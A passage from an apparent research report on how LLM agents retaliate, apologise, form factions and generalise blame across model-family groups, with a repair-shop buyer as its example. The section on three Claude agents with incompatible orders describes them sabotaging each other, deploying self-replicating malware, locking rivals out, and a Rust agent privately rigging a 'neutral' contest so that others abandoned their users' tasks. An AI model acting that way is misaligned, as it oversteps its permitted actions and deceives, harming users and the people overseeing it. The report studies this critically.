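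Part of this error was unavoidable. If both sides have defected for ten rounds and the model can see only those ten, a tit-for-tat player looks the same as one that always defects. The model could tell them apart only by cooperating, which it had come to believe was pointless. The repair shop's agent could make the same error if it kept only its latest records of a seller, because a long enough dispute would displace the records of earlier honest deals.

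### Can an apology end the quarrel?

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested recovery with much newer models. They told two copies of the same model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had supposedly just ended. Each copy could send a short apology, read the other's message and then choose its next move. The table shows what happened when one copy had cheated the other and then apologised.

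| Model | Offender cooperates next | Victim cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

Three of these four models are much more likely to make peace than the older GPT-4 was. As the victim, Gemini 3.1 Pro also forgave far more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, but the two results are not directly comparable because Gemini 3.1 Pro had just read an apology and played with different payoffs. After mutual defection, when both sides shared the blame, GPT-5.5 and Gemini returned to cooperation almost every time.

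The apology itself may not be what makes the victim more likely to cooperate. When Claude cheated and did not apologise, its victim cooperated only 46 per cent of the time, but Claude also cooperated less, at 41 per cent. Whatever made it apologise may have made both copies more willing to cooperate. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised for cheating almost every time, so there are too few cases without an apology to compare. Mistral apologised even when it was the victim, and in the trials with no earlier history both copies then defected every time.

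Claude's apologies also depended on how the other side had behaved. In some trials, the models read about an earlier round too. Claude apologised for its latest offence about 70 per cent of the time if both copies had apologised in that round, but 23 per cent of the time if only Claude had. Agents can apparently reciprocate a refusal to apologise as well as a defection.

In a second experiment, the offender could also take on part of the victim's penalty. GPT-5.5 did this in 29 of the 30 trials in which it had cheated, and Gemini in 8 of 30. Both copies of the model cooperated afterwards in all 37 of these trials. Claude compensated its victim in 14 trials, 3 of which ended in mutual cooperation, compared with 9 of the 16 in which it only apologised. Mistral compensated its victim every time, and the victim cooperated once. Victims sometimes retaliated even after being compensated, but these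 results don't establish the effect of compensation because each model chose whether to offer it.

Some of the failures look like confusion. In one exchange, a copy of Claude proposed that both sides cooperate and then defected. In another, both copies used the word "cooperation" for the move that meant defection, and both defected. Two agents can therefore keep defecting against each other even after agreeing to cooperate.

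These results don't quite show how agents recover from an accident. The offender was told that it had chosen to cheat, so it had no mistake to explain, and the experiment ended after one more move. A seller's agent that had mistyped an address could offer proof of the mistake, which might persuade a victim more than an apology does.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports a single demonstration in which an agent stopped retaliating as soon as the offender made amends through its actions alone. Two agents competed for profit and did best together if both held back. In round 6, the experimenters made one of them grab a larger share. The other raised its own figure to 5, slightly above the 4.69 that would have earned it the most, giving up a little profit to retaliate. In round 7, the experimenters made the offender hold back more than usual, and the victim lowered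 its figure to 3.75.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

Agents at work have to judge for themselves whether another agent has wronged them, whereas players in a game know which moves count as cheating. Three Claude agents misjudged this when they fought over a program in an experiment that Anthropic based on behaviour it had seen in real use. The agents had orders to rewrite the program in different languages. Each had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and the program ran on a fourth.

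Nobody had set out to harm anyone. But when agents found their work undone, they suspected deliberate obstruction, whichever model they ran on, although they could have concluded that somebody else had different orders. Copies of one model tend to act alike, which may help explain why all three sides made the same mistake. Each side then took countermeasures that gave the others real grounds for suspicion, much as in Jervis's spiral model. The sabotage grew more aggressive until it included self-replicating malware.

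Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model and sorted the endings into three kinds:

- Force means that one agent locked the others out, for example by removing their access to the shared machine.
- Passivity means that all but one agent refused to go on taking part.
- A truce means that all three agreed on a resolution, by standing down or in some other way.

The remaining episodes, including dozens with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ran out of time without a settlement. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and Mythos 5 nearly always did so by truce.

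The agents that made peace typically worked out that the others were following conflicting orders and were not hostile, so there was no reason to retaliate. They left notes explaining the conflict, apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that "I behaved badly". Game theory calls this contrition. It worked here partly because the agents could explain themselves, unlike players who can only cooperate or defect.

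Some Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a contest over which language ran the program fastest. The agent working in Rust privately looked for criteria that would favour Rust but seem neutral to the others. It won, and the losers handed over the program. This ended the fight, but two agents dropped what their users had asked for because of a deal those users had not approved. A truce like this can also be a failure for the users, and it would have been better for the agents to stop early and ask them.

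Anthropic suspects that restraint depends on whether a model considers how others will react and whether it has the judgment to stop and defer to a human when its orders are unclear. It blames the worst escalation, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, on their failure to consider the other agents' goals. Anthropic does not conclude from Mythos 5's record that more capable models are simply more peaceful, because Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace. Their greater skill let them use force sooner and more effectively.

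The evidence for this is only suggestive, because it comes from a handful of models made by one company, and the newer models differ from the older ones in training as well as skill. It does show that an agent can be good at making peace and still do serious damage first, and in a market the other side might respond to that damage before the agent apologizes.

### How much depends on the set-up?

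How readily a model retaliates depends partly on its instructions. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), two copies of GPT-5.2 played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time when given a plain description of the character they were to play, but only 23 per cent of the time when given a more descriptive version of the same character.

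The same rewording changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by only 27 points on average against four fixed opponents. The effect was much larger between two copies because each responded to the other, so a small initial difference could grow from round to round. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, but DeepSeek's copies reduced the difference. A shop owner who rewrites an agent's instructions for style could therefore accidentally make it much less cooperative, and testing it against a simple program might not reveal the change.

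The split that El Mir and colleagues found between models also depended on the prompt. In games without a traitor, the split reappeared when the researchers told the agents that each could see only its neighbours' messages. When they imposed the same limits without mentioning them, every agent cooperated. Labels such as "forgiving" or "unforgiving" therefore describe a model in a particular setting and may not hold when the same model works for a different owner.

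Another weakness of these games is that the points are usually worth nothing outside the game. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) left out the cash payments used in a human version of its experiment because models need no incentive to play. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) multiplied every payoff by 0.1 or by 10, which leaves the best strategy unchanged. Cooperation by GPT-4o and two other older models still shifted with the size of the payoffs, and it also differed between English and Vietnamese. An agent that has lost $200 of its owner's money might be more cautious than one that has lost 3 points, or more vindictive, and these games can't show which.

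These experiments also don't show whom else the agent would blame. In the two-player games, the offender was the only possible target. In the stag hunt, no player could single out another for punishment, and in Jung and colleagues' anonymous groups, every agent ran on the same model. The shop's agent might refuse to deal with the first GPT seller again but still readily buy from the second.

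## Does a visible group or model name change how agents treat each other?

An agent that can see which group another agent belongs to may treat it differently before either has done anything. The label effect is the part of that difference that comes from the group's name alone. A quarrel can spread along group lines only if agents pay attention to groups.

Psychologists have studied this question in people since about 1970, when Henri Tajfel sorted schoolboys into two groups on a trivial basis, such as which of two painters they preferred. Each boy then divided points, worth small sums of money, between two others identified only by a code number and a group name, and could give himself nothing. Most boys still favoured their own group, and some gave it less money than they could have if doing so widened its lead over the other group. Psychologists call this the minimal-group design because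 the groups are little more than names.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, ran a version of this experiment with 64 agents on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. The agents played students at one school, split at random into two equal groups. Each agent chose one of 13 columns in a table of payments to two other students. Column 7 treats the two about equally, and lower-numbered columns favour the first student. The three tables they used differed in how much a gain for the first student costs the second.

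| Cost to the second student | Column 1 pays | Column 4 pays | Column 7 pays | Average choice, both students from the agent's group | Average choice, one student from each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About twice the first student's gain | 12 and −21 | 6 and −9 | 0 and 0 | 6.78 | 4.67 |
| The same as the gain | 18 and 6 | 15 and 9 | 12 and 12 | 6.84 | 4.17 |
| About half the gain | 19 and −14 | 7 and −8 | −2 and −2 | 6.78 | 2.84 |

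In the mixed pairs, the student from the agent's own group always came first, so the lower numbers in the last column mean favouritism. The agents favoured their own group with all three tables, even when the outsider lost twice as much as the insider gained. But they did so most with the table where favouritism took the least from the outsider. If they had mainly been trying to hurt outsiders, they would have done so most with the first table, where each step takes the most from the outsider.

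The agents may also have had a selfish motive. They gained nothing from their own choices, but according to the prompt, their final result depended on how others allocated points to them. An agent could have favoured its own group in the hope that other members would do the same for it.

The bias vanished when Wang and colleagues put all 64 agents in one group and told them that the other group was all human. The average choice for mixed pairs rose to between 6.72 and 6.95, no different from the choices for two students of the same group. Wang and colleagues think the model had learned a norm of treating humans well, which overrode its bias. Whether agents favour their own group therefore depends partly on who they believe is in the other one.

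### Small preferences over 500 turns

In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) tested whether such a preference grows when agents interact repeatedly. Ten agents belonged to a group called Kappa and ten to one called Tilon. In each of 500 turns, the program picked one agent and gave it a random partner. The agent could compliment the partner, cooperate with it, offer it an alliance, stay neutral, gossip about a third agent or criticise the partner. Lee repeated this 20 times per condition with each of six small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters).

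Each agent had a trust score between 0 and 1 for every other agent. When agents could not see which group their partners belonged to, average trust within and across groups differed by less than 0.008 for every model. When they could see it, agents from all six models trusted their own group more, and the gap ranged from 0.014 for OLMo to 0.100 for Qwen3.

In one run, a Qwen3 agent met an outsider and then a member of its own group, with a trust score of 0.50 for both. It greeted the outsider politely and complimented the insider. When Lee showed each agent only its own group label and its current partner's, and removed the labels from the list of trust scores, between 34 and 80 per cent of the labels' effect remained.

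The simulation itself enlarges such differences. All trust scores start at 0.5. A compliment raises both agents' trust in each other by 0.15 and cooperation raises it by 0.20, while a neutral greeting changes nothing. The gains accumulate, and each agent sees its current scores before it acts. A higher score after a compliment may make an agent friendlier to that partner at their next meeting, which raises the score again. The gap was still growing at turn 500.

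A rough calculation suggests that most of the growth comes from simple addition. Any two of the 20 agents meet about 2.6 times in 500 turns. Llama agents complimented their own group 11.9 percentage points more often than the other group, so even if nobody reacted to the scores, the trust gap would reach about

0.119 × 0.15 × 2.6 = 0.046.

The measured gap was 0.033, though the maximum score of 1 probably reduced it. Lee did not run a version that hid the scores from the agents, which would have shown how much their reactions to the scores added to the gap.

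So the trust gaps depend heavily on Lee's scoring rules, and the difference in actions is a better measure of what the models did. With visible labels, the largest difference for each model ranged from about 6 percentage points for OLMo to 30 for Qwen3. The paper's abstract gives a range of 5 to 16 points for all six models. That range seems to come from a separate condition in which friendly actions were scarce, and it leaves out OLMo, whose difference there was only half a point.

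Lee added this scarcity condition because psychologists have long argued that competition for resources makes groups more hostile. Each agent could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of its own turns. The trust gap did not grow significantly for any of the six models, and its average fell for all of them. But this was a weak test of the theory, because the two groups were not competing for a prize and the limit gave agents fewer chances to favour one group over the other.

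How far a small bias spreads also depends on how many agents share it. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) modelled populations of 100 agents that exchange yes-or-no opinions and come to trust those they agree with. Biased agents overestimate how much they agree with their own group and underestimate how much they agree with the other. Even without biased agents, the population could split into two camps unrelated to the group names. When enough agents had a strong enough bias, trust followed the names. When the bias was very strong, trust followed the names whatever opinions the agents held.

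This work is mainly theoretical, but Caticha and colleagues also tested its rule for trust on a real language model. The model's trust in a speaker moved in the predicted direction in 86 per cent of 712 tests. Those tests involved no groups, so they support the rule for trust but not the assumed bias.

### When the label is a model name

Kappa and Tilon are invented names, but a marketplace is more likely to display names such as GPT and Qwen, which already mean something to a language model. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) tested real model names in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They mixed agents from up to five families of open models (Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM) in groups of 9, 12 or 25. Each group played two games in which all its members won or lost together.

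In Leader Election, every agent votes for a leader in each round, and the group wins if one candidate gets at least three quarters of the votes within 20 rounds. In Exclusion, every agent votes to remove another agent, and an agent drops out if about two thirds of the votes are against it. The group wins if it shrinks to a set size in time. For example, a group of 12 with four equal families has to shrink to three. In both games, each agent also sends its vote and a short message to two other agents it chooses. Agents get no reward for supporting their own family.

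To find factions, Del Giudice and colleagues recorded how often an agent that received another agent's vote voted the same way in the next round. They drew a network of these agreements and used a standard algorithm to divide it into clusters. They then scored how well the clusters matched the labels, where 1 is a perfect match and a score near 0 is no better than chance. They counted a setting as factional only if the match was statistically significant and agents with the same label agreed significantly more often than agents with different labels.

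Some groups saw no labels and others saw every agent's true family. In a third version, the researchers shuffled the names, so a Qwen agent might be labelled as GPT both to itself and to the other agents. They also replaced the names with colours such as teal and coral. Some colour labels matched the families, while others put agents from different families under the same colour. The table gives the range of scores across group sizes, for groups with equal and unequal families.

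| What the agents saw | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True family names | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Colours that cut across families | 0.18–0.31 | 0.72–0.95 |

Factions formed in all 24 settings with true or shuffled names, in every setting with colours, and in none of the 12 without labels. When the names were shuffled, factions followed the announced name rather than the real architecture. Scores for how well factions matched the true families were between 0.03 and 0.13 in all but two settings. In those two, the shuffling happened to give all the real members of one family the same false name.

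The agents had little chance of noticing that a label was false. When Del Giudice and colleagues asked the models which family they belonged to, models without a label answered correctly 35 per cent of the time, and models with a false label repeated it 78 per cent of the time. In one election, a Qwen model labelled GPT told another agent that "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence", then switched its vote to a candidate labelled GPT.

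Visible names also made groups less successful. The next table includes a third task, in which agents elected a leader whose answer to a graduate-level science question counted for the whole group.

| Task and group size | Success with no labels | With shuffled names | With true names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election, 9 agents | 100% | 97% | 96% |
| Leader Election, 12 agents | 99% | 96% | 86% |
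| Leader Election, 25 agents | 99% | 85% | 84% |
| Exclusion, 9 agents | 100% | 95% | 89% |
| Exclusion, 12 agents | 82.5% | 57.5% | 50% |
| Exclusion, 25 agents | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Science questions, 9 agents | 82% | 72% | 75% |
| Science questions, 12 agents | 72% | 62% | 64% |

Del Giudice and colleagues report an overall fall from 96 to 81 per cent, which matches the average of the first five rows. This figure leaves out Exclusion with 25 agents, which was nearly impossible even without labels. Groups that saw true names also needed about 30 per cent more rounds and 55 per cent more text to reach a decision.

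One of the science questions shows how a label can lead to a wrong answer. A Qwen agent had the right answer but backed another Qwen agent that had a wrong one, on the grounds that Qwen models are usually reliable. It also chose to message two Qwen agents, and when both replied with the wrong answer, it switched to that answer. Six rounds later, the agent it had backed won the group's election with seven of the nine votes, and the group got the question wrong.

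The factions may come from a need to coordinate rather than from loyalty. Agents that must agree on one of twelve equally suitable candidates need something to coordinate on, and a shared name is an obvious choice. This would explain why arbitrary colours worked as well as real names. But names don't help agents coordinate well when they split a group into blocs too small to win, and groups without labels did better.

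The rules may also have suggested a contest between families. The prompt for Leader Election described the leader as the group's only direct channel to humans, a role agents might want for their own family. In Exclusion, the target size always equalled the size of the smallest family, so the survivors could all come from one family.

### Whom do agents believe?

A name can also change how much weight an agent gives to what others say. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) asked 12 open models questions with one right answer and showed them replies from seven other agents, all giving the same wrong answer. The table shows how often the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one.

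| Who gave the wrong answer | Own group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Model families | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Arbitrary groups (Blue and Green) | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |

Without any labels, the figure was 13.3 per cent, a baseline that helps separate trust in one's own group from distrust of the other. For model families, the fall to 6.9 per cent was statistically significant and the rise to 16.4 was not, so the clearer effect was distrust of outsiders. The other family was always GPT, but GPT's reputation cannot fully explain the result, since an arbitrary colour had a larger effect. Humans were an exception, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, since the fall from 13.3 to 11.8 per cent could easily be chance.

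Distrust was useful in this experiment because the majority was always wrong, but it can also do harm. Soffer and colleagues added one agent that gave the right answer. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group and the dissenter came from the other group, the models followed the majority in 21.4 per cent of cases, compared with 16.7 per cent when no agent dissented. These figures are averages over all three kinds of group. If the same happened in a market, a GPT agent's accurate warning about a dishonest Claude seller could make Claude buyers trust that seller more.

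Most of these effects disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering. They then followed a majority 6.7 per cent of the time when it was unlabelled, 8.1 per cent when it came from their own group and 5.6 per cent when it came from the other group. Neither labelled rate differed significantly from the unlabelled one. However, reasoning does not reliably prevent factions, since the agents in Del Giudice and colleagues' games often reasoned at great length and still formed them.

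### Does the preference survive a personal cost?

Agents in these experiments could favour their group without giving up anything of their own, so Chen tested what happens when they do have to give something up. Each society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. To isolate the effect of the names, Chen asked each agent to divide ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, without any record of earlier play. Each agent chose once with the group names visible and once with them hidden, and did not remember one choice when making the other. In one version of the task the agent had to give away all ten points, and in the other it could keep as many as it liked.

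Chen ran both versions on 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. For seven of these models, the table shows how many more points an agent gave its own group than the other group because of the label alone.

| Model | Label effect when giving is free | Label effect when giving is costly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 |
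| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

Twelve of the 15 OpenAI models had a label effect above 3 points when agents gave up nothing by giving. Across these twelve, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 when agents could keep points for themselves.

Chen suggests that a free choice between two groups invites a model to act out its membership. Results from different prompt wordings support this. In the free version, GPT-4.1 mini gave all ten points to one side in more than half of its answers when it was stated in the prompt that agents would receive nothing either way, but in only a quarter when that sentence was removed. Calling the groups "teams" raised the label effect to the maximum of ten points for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra. When giving was costly, the label effect remained small under every wording that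 Chen tried.

Part of the decline is arithmetic, though, because an agent that keeps four points has only six to divide and cannot favour its group by ten. In the test of different wordings, GPT-4.1 mini kept about four points and its label effect fell to about 2.6, which is still more than 40 per cent of what it gave away, compared with 62 per cent when it gave up nothing by giving. Having to give up its own points made the agent less generous to everybody as well as less biased.

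Labels alone had almost no effect on three of the newest models in either version. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always treated the two groups alike. However, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 strongly favoured their own group after reading a record in which each group had favoured itself. Wang and colleagues, Lee, Soffer and colleagues and Del Giudice and colleagues all used older, smaller or open models, so their results may not carry over to the strongest agents now in use.

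Chen's result is also a reason to expect weaker factions when agents have individual stakes, which they did not have in Del Giudice and colleagues' games. Factions in those games did hurt the groups, which lost games they would probably have won without labels. But a loss shared by the whole group may restrain an agent less than the loss of points it could have kept for itself.

None of these experiments combined real model names with a personal cost, the situation a purchasing agent faces when it spends its owner's money. If the effect of a real name is as small as the one Chen measured, the repair shop's Claude agent might choose a Claude seller over a GPT seller when their offers are equal, but buy from the GPT seller if its phone is clearly cheaper.

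### Preference is not hostility

When the labels became visible in Lee's simulation, no model criticised or gossiped more. The agents gave more compliments and offers of cooperation to their own group and more neutral greetings to the other. Falcon agents withheld friendliness from outsiders. Average trust within groups stayed at 0.67, the same as with hidden labels, while trust across groups ended at 0.62. In Weisel's terms, the agents denied help to the other group but did not harm it.

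The preference can become more hostile if the instructions suggest a contest. In another set of runs, Lee told agents that cohesion could give their group an advantage and that competition between the groups mattered. Qwen3 then gossiped 7.4 percentage points more often when its partner was an outsider, although it had hardly gossiped under the neutral instructions. Models can also treat groups as rivals when nobody has mentioned a contest. Under the neutral instructions, a Qwen3 agent said it was reserved towards an outsider because the two came from "rival groups".

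The rules of a task can also turn favouritism into harm. In Exclusion, every agent has to vote against somebody each round, so agents that protect their own family must vote against the others. One agent proposed removing a member of the GPT family to cut it from three agents to two, while the other families kept three each. The target had done nothing wrong, and an agent in its position could take such a vote as an attack even if the proposer was only trying to win.

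In an ordinary market, favouritism would be harder to notice. Lee points out that a list of what agents did would look normal, because the bias is entirely in who received each action. A GPT seller would need records of many buyers' choices to discover a preference for Claude sellers. GPT sellers could lose a good deal of business over time without any of them having an offence to retaliate for.

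## Do agents hold one agent's offence against the rest of its group?

After seeing a group behave the same way many times, language-model agents readily expect the same of members they have never met. They seem to generalise much less from a single offence, but the main evidence for this concerns a cheat from the agent's own group, whereas the repair shop's Claude agent lost its money to an outsider. No published study seems to have measured how agents treat the innocent colleagues of an outsider who cheated them.

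### Repeated conduct carries over to strangers

Most of the evidence comes from Chen's point-sharing experiments. After ten rounds, an agent has a log of about thirty entries showing who gave what to whom and which group everyone belongs to. The agent then divides points once more between one member of each group, and can also keep some for itself. The history effect is the agent's favouritism with the log minus its favouritism when it knows only the group labels.

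On 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, the history effect was between about 3.5 and 8 points out of 10. On GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, the log added 7.75 points to the much smaller effect of the label. The effect on Terra was almost that large after only two rounds. On GPT-5.4 it levelled off after five, and on GPT-4.1 it was still growing after ten.

Chen then introduced two newcomers, one in each group, who had not yet dealt with anyone. The favouritism extended to them on 13 of the 15 models. On GPT-4.1 mini it was 3.49 points with the newcomers and 3.77 with familiar agents. It depended on the group labels. When Chen gave familiar agents new names but left their labels visible, the favouritism barely changed on 11 models. When Chen also hid the labels, it fell to about zero on 14. Buyers who can see which model a seller runs on could therefore judge an honest GPT seller with no record of its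 own by the record of other GPT sellers.

The size of the effect depends on the wording of the prompt. With GPT-4.1 mini, it disappeared when Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, but the nine stronger models showed a clear effect under all four wordings.

### A custom or a grudge?

If each group favours itself for ten rounds, an agent's own side has treated it well and the other side has treated it badly, so the history effect could be gratitude, resentment or imitation. To help distinguish these, Chen replaced the real logs with invented ones. The table shows how many more points agents gave their own group than the other when labels were hidden and they could recognise the candidates only from the log. A negative number means they favoured the other group.

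| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | The agent's own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.23 | 1.18 | −8.10 | −5.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
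| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

After an even-handed history, every model treated the two groups almost equally. Agents that had watched their own group favour the other one also favoured the other group. Chen concludes that agents conform to the behaviour they have observed and have no lasting attachment to their group.

Reciprocity could produce the same reversal, because an agent whose own group favours outsiders gets little from that group. But two other results fit imitation better. In one version, the log contained only the agent's own past decisions, so it didn't show how others had treated the agent. Thirteen of the 15 OpenAI models still favoured their own group by between 4.5 and about 8 points. In another experiment, Chen scripted the agent's move to a different group. On 14 of 15 models, the agent then gave more to strangers from its new group than to strangers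 from its old one. This is hard to explain by a grudge, because an agent with a grudge against a group would be unlikely to drop it after being given that group's label.

The agents seem to learn a custom of favouring their own group and to follow it with whichever group label they currently have, so most of the history effect is probably not blame. A shared log full of Claude buyers choosing Claude sellers might therefore turn the repair shop's agent against GPT sellers even if none of them had ever cheated.

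Agents can keep up a custom of this kind by copying it, without any offence. When GPT-6 Astra played the ten rounds for real, it split the points evenly in 590 of 592 decisions, so it never saw any favouritism to copy. When given an invented log in which both groups favoured themselves, it favoured its own group by 5.61 points. The same model could therefore settle into either pattern, depending on how the first rounds went. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, since it copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own.

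### A good seller in a bad group

The last column of the table is most relevant to the honest GPT seller. In those logs each group favours its own members, but the insider the agent now faces has given it 0 to 2 points out of 10 every time, and the outsider has given it 8 to 10. Eleven of the OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider. The four smallest favoured the stingy insider, and one of them, GPT-4.1 mini, gave the insider 4.31 points more than the outsider.

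Capable models follow an individual's record when they have one, so a GPT seller that has dealt honestly with the shop before should be fairly safe from its colleagues' reputation. The second seller in the story lacks this protection because the shop has never dealt with it. Visible labels also weaken the protection, as the mid-sized models GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o moved back towards judging by group when Chen displayed labels in this test.

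### One cheat in a long record

Agents on almost all models gave nothing to a member of their own group that Chen had exposed as a cheat, while their preference for the cheat's uninvolved colleagues moved by less than one point. On eight of the models, that change was statistically equivalent to zero.

The agents nevertheless talked as if the scandal reflected on the whole group. Agents on all 15 models reported less pride in the group, and on eight models the share that would volunteer which group they belonged to fell from at least 94 per cent to at most 29 per cent. On 14 models, nearly all agents gave up a point to disown the cheat in public. Among the Claude models, every Haiku 4.5 agent did so, but only 12 per cent of Sonnet 5.5 agents and no Opus 5.5 agents did. None of this changed how the agents treated the cheat's colleagues. Similarly, when a member won a prize and shared it with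 the group, only agents on the two smallest models treated the other members differently.

Chen's explanation is that one act changes an individual's reputation, while agents infer a group's norm from repeated behaviour. That may be right, but the length of the record could explain the result just as well. The scandal was added to a record of about thirty events. If every entry counted equally, each would account for about a quarter of a point of Terra's 7.75-point history effect, too little to stand out. After only two rounds, when the log had about six entries, the effect on Terra was already 7.4 points, or more than one point per entry. A single fraud might therefore have a much stronger effect on an agent with a short record, such as the shop, which had bought from a GPT seller only once.

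A change of less than one point toward each bystander can still do harm in a large group. In the earlier example of ten buyers and ten sellers, a cheated buyer became 8 percentage points less likely to cooperate with each seller. Points and probabilities aren't strictly comparable, but that would be roughly 0.8 points on a ten-point scale, which is below Chen's threshold. Across ten sellers, it added up to 0.8 further defections for each original one.

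Chen ran the same scandal with a cheat from the other group. Several of the smaller models, and o3, gave this outsider between 1 and 4.3 points less than they gave a cheat from their own group. Chen does not report how the models treated the rest of the outsider's group, which is the comparison relevant to the repair shop's case. That comparison might have shown little for the stronger OpenAI models anyway, because after ten rounds of mutual favouritism they were already giving outsiders no points.

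### When the group is all an agent knows

*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), studies a situation closer to that of a buyer with a short record. Language models acted as hiring consultants in an invented town. For each of 40 vacancies, they chose among four new applicants, one from each of four invented villages, and then learned whether the hire had succeeded. About nine in ten hires did, regardless of village.

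The models still sorted the villages into different kinds of job, more strictly than human participants did, and the newer and larger models did so most strictly. They stopped experimenting too early. Once an applicant from Tufa has done well as a lawyer, a model has good reason to hire another Tufa lawyer and little reason to find out whether someone from Reku would do equally well. Similarly, a buyer that avoids GPT sellers after one fraud doesn't find out whether other GPT sellers are honest.

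Relevant facts about individual applicants reduced sorting by ethnic group more than irrelevant ones did. In a version about finding cities for refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered Wu and colleagues' sorting index by 0.70, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. Gemini and Claude still sorted by ethnic group to some extent when they knew people's age and education.

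This is evidence about quick generalisation, not about blame. An unsuitable hire has not wronged anybody, and the models stuck with their early choices mainly because those choices succeeded. When Wu and colleagues lowered the success rate to one in ten, most models tried more alternatives and sorted less by group, presumably because a failure gave them a reason to look elsewhere. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. Still, the result makes Chen's scandal test less reassuring, because it suggests that a few outcomes can shape a model's view of a group for a long time if no earlier record outweighs them.

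### Five rounds of attack

Chen also had the other group exclude, blame and rob the agent's group for five rounds, which is much worse than a single offence. If agents routinely retaliated against groups, this should have made them favour their own side more. GPT-4o did, by 2.4 points, but GPT-5.1 favoured its own side 2.0 points less than before, and there was no general effect across the models. Some models could not have favoured their own side more, because they were already giving outsiders nothing.

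Before the attacks, GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly between two strangers, one from each group, so it had plenty of room to change. After the attacks, its stated attachment to its own group rose by 4.5 on a scale from −6 to +6, and it changed how it treated the agents it knew. But it still split its points evenly between the strangers, however severe the attacks had been. This is the best evidence so far that a strong model can hold an attack against the attackers without holding it against everyone who shares their group label.

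Many of the victims switched teams when they could. In societies with a third, neutral team, agents could give up 3 of their 10 points to switch. On 13 models, no agent did so when there had been no attack. After attacks by the other group, every agent on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra switched, as did 30 to 72 per cent on the GPT-5 flagships, o3 and o4-mini. At least 82 per cent of those who left joined the neutral team. If agents in a market responded this way, the groups would trade less with each other, but they would also have fewer occasions to retaliate.

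Betrayal by an agent's own group had a stronger effect. In this version, two named members of the group targeted the agent for five rounds while the rest went along with it. On 12 of 15 models, agents then gave much less to the members who had only gone along, and on Terra the drop was 8.8 points. Agents kept 8 or 9 of the 10 points for themselves rather than giving them to the other group, or to a neutral team where there was one.

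This is the closest any of these experiments comes to agents punishing a whole group. But members who go along with a theft are not innocent bystanders, so a victim has good reason to distrust them. The agents also gave little to anybody else, so what looks like group punishment may be at least partly wariness of everyone.

The effect lasted. On GPT-4.1, the victim's attachment to its group was −2.5 after the betrayal and still −2.1 fifteen quiet rounds later if nobody did anything to repair the damage. Agents that only watched a fellow member suffer also became less attached to the group, by about half as much as the victim. Vicarious retribution starts when a witness takes the victim's side, but the witnesses' loss of attachment was a questionnaire response, and Chen does not describe witnesses taking revenge.

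### Do real model names change the picture?

All of Chen's groups had arbitrary names, but Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, used agents from six real model families. In their game, five agents each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a common pool, which grows by 60 per cent before they share it equally. Each agent does best by putting in nothing and taking its share of what the others put in. In most versions, an elected manager can fine agents that put in nothing.

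The agents normally knew one another only by number. In one experiment, Seyedin and colleagues displayed the model names, and nothing changed. They also told agents that the other players were all human, all AI, a mixture, or of unknown type. For five of the six models, cooperation changed by less than five percentage points. The sixth, Qwen, cooperated 96.5 per cent of the time with players it was told were human and 88.5 per cent with players of unknown type.

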